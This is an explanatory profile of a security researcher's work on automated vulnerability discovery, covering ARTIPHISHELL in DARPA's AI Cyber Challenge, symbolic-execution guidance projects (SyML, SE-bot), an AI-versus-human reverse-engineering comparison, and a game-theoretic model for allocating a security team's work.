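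A system earned up to two points for proving that a flaw existed with an input that made the program fail, and up to six for a patch that removed the flaw without breaking anything. It could also earn points by judging whether warnings from code scanners were correct, and by linking each proof to the matching patch and warning. Proofs, patches and judgements lost value over time, falling to half by the deadline. Too many wrong submissions reduced a project's whole score.

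### How ARTIPHISHELL works

Shellphish's system, ARTIPHISHELL, had 53 components, and Zhang and colleagues judged that it covered more techniques than any other finalist. UC Santa Barbara's *Shellphish Submits ARTIPHISHELL to the Final Round of the DARPA AI Cyber* (2025) counts more than sixty AI agents in it, presumably because some components contained several.

It looked for flaws in two ways at once. Fuzzers ran each program on many inputs, and when they got stuck at some part of the code, a language model wrote a short script to generate inputs that would get past it. Separately, the system combined votes from several analysis tools and language models to identify the most suspicious code. Agents then tried to confirm each suspected flaw by finding an input that reached the code and changing that input until the program failed. The two methods shared results. For example, an input that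 had reached suspicious code without causing a failure gave the fuzzers a good starting point.

Once the system could reproduce a failure, it looked for the cause, since a program often crashes some distance from the mistake in its code. To write a patch, it could either let an agent explore the code freely or use conventional analysis to gather the relevant facts for a language model, which wrote the patch in a single attempt. ARTIPHISHELL then rebuilt the program, reran the inputs that had caused the failure, ran the project's own tests and fuzzed the patched version for five minutes. A language model also checked whether the patch fixed the flaw or only hid the symptom.

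Shellphish's system usually waited at least an hour before submitting a patch. One patch can fix several failures with the same cause, and waiting helped the system choose the smallest set of patches that covered all the failures, although the delay lost it some points. This strategy resembles the timing problems Bao had studied, but Zhang and colleagues do not say which team members designed it.

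### Bao's part in the team

ASU News' *Jackpot! ASU hackers win $2M at Vegas AI competition* (2024) names Bao as one of Shellphish's four faculty advisers at Arizona State and says she helped develop ARTIPHISHELL, the team's entry. Doupé, Wang and Shoshitaishvili organised the company behind it, the Shellphish Support Syndicate. The 25-person team also included researchers from Purdue University and from UC Santa Barbara, where Giovanni Vigna and Christopher Kruegel led the work. Bao was also one of seven co-investigators, under Wang, on a separate ARPA-H project from 2023 to 2025 to build a cyber reasoning system for health software.

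The team received $1 million in March 2024 to begin work. That August, it was one of seven teams out of 42 to advance from the semifinal, and it received another $2 million.

### The final of August 2025

Shellphish came fifth. The totals below also include points for judging warnings and linking results, less any penalties.

| Team | Points for proving flaws | Points for patches | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
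| Team Atlanta | 79.6 | 171.0 | 392.8 |
| Trail of Bits | 52.4 | 100.9 | 219.4 |
| Theori | 54.3 | 101.6 | 210.7 |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 52.3 | 68.8 | 153.7 |
| Shellphish | 47.8 | 54.3 | 135.9 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 70.1 | 14.2 | 105.0 |
| Lacrosse | 1.5 | 4.9 | 9.6 |

Only the top three won further prizes, of $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million. UC Santa Barbara later described ARTIPHISHELL as among the top five systems in the world. It was in the top five in the contest, but the description omits that there were only seven finalists.

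Every patch Shellphish submitted was correct, compared with 83.8% for the winner and 31.7% for Theori, and it had the smallest penalty of any team. Zhang and colleagues attribute this accuracy partly to strict filtering and partly to which flaws it happened to patch. A system that submits only its safest patches will look accurate, and Shellphish earned less than a third of the winner's points for patching.

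Reliability was the bigger problem. The study concludes that Shellphish over-engineered its system and missed flaws that simpler methods could find, partly because of a configuration fault. The group that reached this conclusion includes competitors, but it tested the claim. Under laboratory conditions, ordinary fuzzing alone found 34 of the 63 planted flaws. The group estimates that a system that reliably applied only standard techniques would have finished in the top three. Several rivals had worse breakdowns, and the second- and third-placed systems stopped working partway through.

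Together, the finalists found 77% of the planted flaws and took an average of 45 minutes to produce a patch, according to DARPA figures cited by the ACTION AI Institute. The institute reports 18 zero-days, while the later study reports 25, of which the systems patched 12.

The institute also puts the average cost of finding and patching a vulnerability at about $152, which can't be the full cost per flaw. Team Atlanta spent roughly $103,000 (87% of its computing budget and 59% of its language-model budget), enough to find and patch about 680 flaws at $152 each. The figure is probably spending divided by a much larger number of smaller tasks.

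All seven teams have open-sourced their systems through the AI Cyber Challenge's *Open Source Archive*. Wil Gibbs, a doctoral student who co-led the Shellphish team and co-wrote *Greenhouse*, now runs the start-up Artiphishell, which has raised about $1.5 million. Its product tries to reproduce each warning from a company's existing scanners and writes patches for those it can reproduce. Gibbs told AZ Big Media that in a test on 1,000 warnings, about 50 turned out to be real vulnerabilities.

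## Teaching machines to guide program analysis, 2023 to 2026

Two of the grants Bao has won since 2023 are for symbolic execution, the technique Arbiter used to filter out false alarms. It can find flaws that random testing would almost always miss, but in a large program an expert usually has to guide it. Her SE-bot project is an attempt to automate that guidance.

### How symbolic execution works

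Suppose a program reads three whole numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*, and crashes only if *a* is over 100, *b* is zero and *c* is 7,331. If *c* is 32 bits long, a fuzzer that picks values at random has about a one in four billion chance of guessing *c* on each try.

Symbolic execution runs the program with *a*, *b* and *c* as unknowns. At the first check, both outcomes are possible, so the tool splits the run into two copies and records *a* > 100 for one and *a* ≤ 100 for the other. Each copy splits again at the second and third checks, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 paths, each with its own three conditions. One of the eight leads to the crash. A solver, a program that finds values meeting a set of conditions, then produces an input for that path, such as *a* = 101, *b* = 0, *c* = 7,331. An analyst can run the program on that input to confirm the crash.

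Every independent check doubles the number of paths, so thirty checks give about 1.07 billion paths (2³⁰). At a thousand paths a second, a tool would need about 12 days to follow them all. Forty checks would take about 35 years. Even a small application can contain thousands of branching points, according to ASU News' *Researcher creates AI-powered tools to outsmart hackers* (2025). Researchers call this problem path explosion, and because of it, someone has to choose which paths to explore.

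The choice can be easy for a person. *SyML* (Ruaro, Dresel and colleagues, 2021) describes a short program with three options. The first reads a name and compares each of 100 characters with the letter A, a harmless loop that could create around 10³⁰ paths. The second prints a welcome message. The third reads a name of any length into a space of 100 bytes, then checks whether the user is an administrator. An experienced analyst would go straight to the third, because a long name would overwrite adjacent memory. A tool that explores paths in a fixed order might never get past the first option.

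### Learning from crashes

Bao was the fourth of nine authors on *SyML*, the forerunner of SE-bot. Earlier tools had used fixed rules, such as preferring code they had not yet reached. Ruaro and colleagues argued that each rule suits only some kinds of flaw. Memory errors, for example, often appear only after a program has run the same code many times, so a tool that always moves on to new code is likely to miss them.

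They trained a model to make the choice instead, using 232 binaries from the Cyber Grand Challenge and more than 400 inputs known to crash them. At each branch on the way to a crash, the researchers recorded features of both the side the program took and the side it did not. These included the size and complexity of the current function, how often the code read or wrote memory, and whether the branch left a loop. They also looked up to two blocks of code ahead, since looking further took longer without improving the predictions. The model learned from these examples to estimate which side of a new branch was more likely to lead to a vulnerability, and SyML explored the most promising paths first.

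SyML triggered 18 distinct vulnerabilities in the test programs, compared with 11 for the best earlier technique. None of the earlier techniques had found three of the 18. The team also tried the trained models on three known flaws in real Linux programs and reported that the learned patterns carried over. The comparison with earlier techniques is encouraging, but three Linux flaws are too few to show how well the method works outside the contest.

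He, Sivanrupan and colleagues addressed the same problem that year in *Learning to Explore Paths for Symbolic Execution* (2021). The field has remained small. *SoK*, the survey of AI in binary analysis, lists only one of its 246 papers under symbolic path discovery, though its selection rules may have excluded others.

### SE-bot

Bao received a 2025 CAREER award, a US National Science Foundation (NSF) grant for early-career researchers, to develop SE-bot over five years. SyML had learned from crashes, but for SE-bot Bao had collected examples of how skilled analysts guide symbolic execution, ASU News reported in August 2025. Her team was using these examples to train a model that could make similar choices.

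The NSF abstract, reproduced on the grants website FindGrants, describes three parts of the project. The first uses machine learning and hand-written rules to detect when symbolic execution is slowing down. The second speeds it up, for example by changing the order in which it explores paths or executing only part of the program. The third predicts a slowdown and acts before it happens.

These parts correspond to two versions of the tool, a responsive one that reacts to trouble and a proactive one that tries to avoid it. In the three-option program, the responsive version would presumably notice the paths multiplying in the letter-counting loop and set them aside. The proactive version would recognise the loop beforehand and either not enter it or handle it with less computation. Bao compared this to a driver who predicts that a traffic light is about to change. The proactive version could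 save more time, but it is riskier because a wrong prediction could make the tool skip code that contains a flaw.

FindGrants lists the award as up to $292,000, which may be only the part NSF has committed so far, with an end date of 31 July 2030. The term is five years, so it probably began around August 2025. Bao has promised to release both versions as open source, but she does not appear to have published any results from SE-bot yet.

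### Do machines still need the experts' examples?

SE-bot's design assumes that a machine can learn experts' judgement well from their recorded choices. AI agents have since become good at a closely related task without learning from such records.

Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026), in *Humans vs. Machines*, compared nine agents with people at reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does from its binary. The human results came from *Decompiling the Synergy*, a study by Zion Leonahenahe Basque and other colleagues of Bao's. That study had 48 participants work on two small programs and found that people did better with help from a language model. Wang co-wrote *Humans vs. Machines*, but Bao was not an author of either paper.

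One program, RPC, used its own network protocol and generated passwords from the time of day. The other, Secrets, was an encrypted file manager with weak keys. Each had seven things for an analyst to work out. The agents used IDA and tried each program five times. The table gives average scores out of seven, with people ranked by points per unit of time.

| Analyst | RPC | Secrets |
|---|---|---|
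| Ten best people | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| Middle 28 people | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| Ten weakest people | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 6.6 | 6.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6 | 2.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.2 | 3.2 |

The other three models scored almost nothing on RPC and between 2.0 and 2.4 on Secrets. The researchers could statistically rule out that the top three were more than one point worse than the best people. These agents averaged about 11 minutes per program, while the best people took 75 minutes on RPC and 47 on Secrets, even though the ranking favoured fast workers.

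The instructions described the task but suggested no strategy, and the successful agents did not work like people. On RPC, about 82% of their moves between functions went to code with no direct connection to the function they had just read, compared with 7% for the best people. About 86% of the functions people opened were ones they had already seen, versus 8% for the agents. A model trained to imitate the experts might have picked up this habit of rereading, which people presumably need because they cannot keep so much code in their heads.

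Some of the weaker models also seem to have been limited more by an inconvenient way of working than by a lack of expertise. Gemma 4's score on RPC rose from 3.2 to 6.8 when it received the whole decompiled program at once instead of having to request it piece by piece. SyML, too, had learned to choose better paths without anyone recording an expert's decisions.

Still, these results do not make SE-bot's approach obsolete. Both programs were small, and the strong agents could read most of their functions, but nobody can follow a billion paths. Symbolic execution may also require thousands of choices in one run, so each has to be made quickly and with little computation. A small model trained on experts' choices could suit this better than a large language model. Doria and colleagues also compared the length of 4,000 real programs with the amount of text a model can take in at once. With a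 limit of a million tokens (short pieces of text), the share of programs that were too long even after decompilation ranged from 1.9% to 39.1% depending on the type, and was highest for Windows applications.

The agents may also have had an unfair advantage, because the two programs and their source code were public before some of the models finished training. The training data presumably also included a lot of what human analysts have written about their work, so the agents still relied on human expertise to some extent. *SoK* finds that practical reverse engineering still relies heavily on human experts and that AI complements the older methods. But it covers papers going back to 2015, so it is a better guide to the field as a whole than to the strongest agents of 2026.

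Recorded examples look less necessary than they did when Bao proposed the project, at least for understanding small programs. For symbolic execution, a fair test would compare SE-bot with a general-purpose agent given the same symbolic execution tool, time and budget.

### Her other projects

Arizona State University also lists these research and education grants, besides the health-software project that ended in 2025. A principal investigator leads a project.

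| Project | Sponsor | Dates | Bao's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolizing Viability: practical symbolic execution | NSF | May 2023 to April 2027 | Principal investigator |
| Assessing Cyber Training by Cyber Operation Mistakes | Office of Naval Research | July 2023 to June 2026 | Not stated |
| SENPAI: cyber-physical systems | DARPA | January 2024 to August 2027 | Principal investigator |
| American Cybersecurity Education Institute | DARPA | April 2024 to April 2026 | Co-investigator |

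The NSF project on practical symbolic execution began about two years before SE-bot, with Shoshitaishvili as co-investigator. SENPAI (*Strategic Exploration, Navigation, and Patching of Abstracted Integrations for Cyber-Physical Systems*) extends Bao's interests to cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical equipment. Its name suggests that it combines strategy with program repair. The Navy project, judging by its title, uses trainees' mistakes to assess their training.

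Bao was an assistant professor when ASU News reported the CAREER award in August 2025. Arizona State University has since promoted her to associate professor.

### Sharing out a security team's work

Bao has also continued her work on game theory. The 2017 model dealt with one vulnerability at a time, but a large company has many and too few people to fix them all at once. *Teamwork Makes the Defense Work* (2025) studies how such a company should divide up the work. Bao was the last author, after Siyu Liu and Rida Bazzi of Arizona State and Fei Fang of Carnegie Mellon.

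Their model is a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds to it. The defender decides how likely it is to fix each vulnerability, and the attacker then targets the vulnerability with the highest expected gain. A fix counts only when all of its tasks are finished, such as tracing the fault, writing a patch and testing it. Each analyst has limited hours, and the time needed varies by analyst and task. In the harder version of the problem, some tasks can't start until others are finished.

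Suppose vulnerability A is worth 10 to the attacker and B is worth 5, a fixed vulnerability is worth nothing, and the team has time to fix only one. To hold the attacker's expected gain to 4, the team must fix A with probability 0.6, since 10 × 0.4 = 4, and B with probability 0.2, since 5 × 0.8 = 4. This is possible because the two probabilities add up to 0.8, which is less than 1. Holding the gain to 3 is impossible because it would take probabilities of 0.7 and 0.4, which add up to 1.1. The best plan is to fix A with probability 2/3 and B with probability 1/3, which holds the attacker's expected gain from either to about 3.3.

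If a vulnerability is worth *u* to the attacker unfixed and *c* fixed, holding the attacker's gain to *v* requires fixing it with probability (*u* − *v*) / (*u* − *c*) whenever *u* is greater than *v*. A lower *v* always requires at least as much work. The paper proves from this that a team that cannot hold the attacker to a certain gain cannot hold the attacker to any lower one.

Their algorithm, SWING, can therefore find the best plan by repeatedly halving the range of possible gains. If the team can achieve the gain in the middle of the range, SWING tries a lower one; otherwise it tries a higher one. The paper's pseudocode reverses these two steps, presumably by mistake. Checking what a team can achieve is much harder with dozens of people than in the example. SWING checks by looking for a mix of work plans that each fit within everyone's hours and together give the required probabilities.

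SWING produced better strategies than Gurobi, a commercial solver, and ran about twice as fast. The researchers also applied it to the weekly work of 38 analysts at a large, unnamed technology company. They report that the average detection rate for high-risk vulnerabilities rose from 10% to 90.91%, although the tasks SWING assigned were to fix vulnerabilities already reported. A ninefold gain from rearranging the same people's work would mean that the old arrangement was very poor, and outsiders cannot check this without knowing which company it was.

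The new model has no ricochets, and the attacker strikes only once. These simplifications remove much of what made the 2017 game distinctive, but they make the model applicable to a decision that companies face every week.

### Her public views

In the August 2025 interview with ASU News, Bao argued that companies underinvest in security because it helps them avoid losses but does not earn them money. Her paper with Liu found that making existing analysts more efficient was more cost-effective than hiring more.

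She also said that universities exist to do high-risk, high-reward research. SE-bot is a reasonable example, since it may not work and will be free if it does, though this view also suits the university that published it. Bao defended open-source release by saying that it saves other researchers from rebuilding the same tools.

Bao said many students lose confidence when they learn how thoroughly they must understand a system before they can protect it. She recommends practical exercises with immediate feedback, including capture-the-flag contests. Her CAREER project includes summer camps for high school students, video tutorials and work on pwn.college, which people in more than 100 countries use. She does not appear to have made any public statement about the risks of AI in general.

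"We're not trying to replace people," Bao said of SE-bot. She wants developers to be able to find vulnerabilities in their own code without a doctorate in security. In 2018, she had argued for autonomy because people would become too slow to decide what to do about every flaw. The two positions are compatible, since SE-bot would only find flaws and leave people to decide how to respond.

But "not replacing people" is truer of developers than of specialists, because SE-bot would take over a judgement that specialists now make. Bao hopes a machine will one day make it better than they do. She told ASU News that the shortage of security staff calls for teaching computers to think like people, not hiring more people. The same article reports nearly 750,000 open security jobs in the United States, so SE-bot is probably little threat to specialists' jobs for now.
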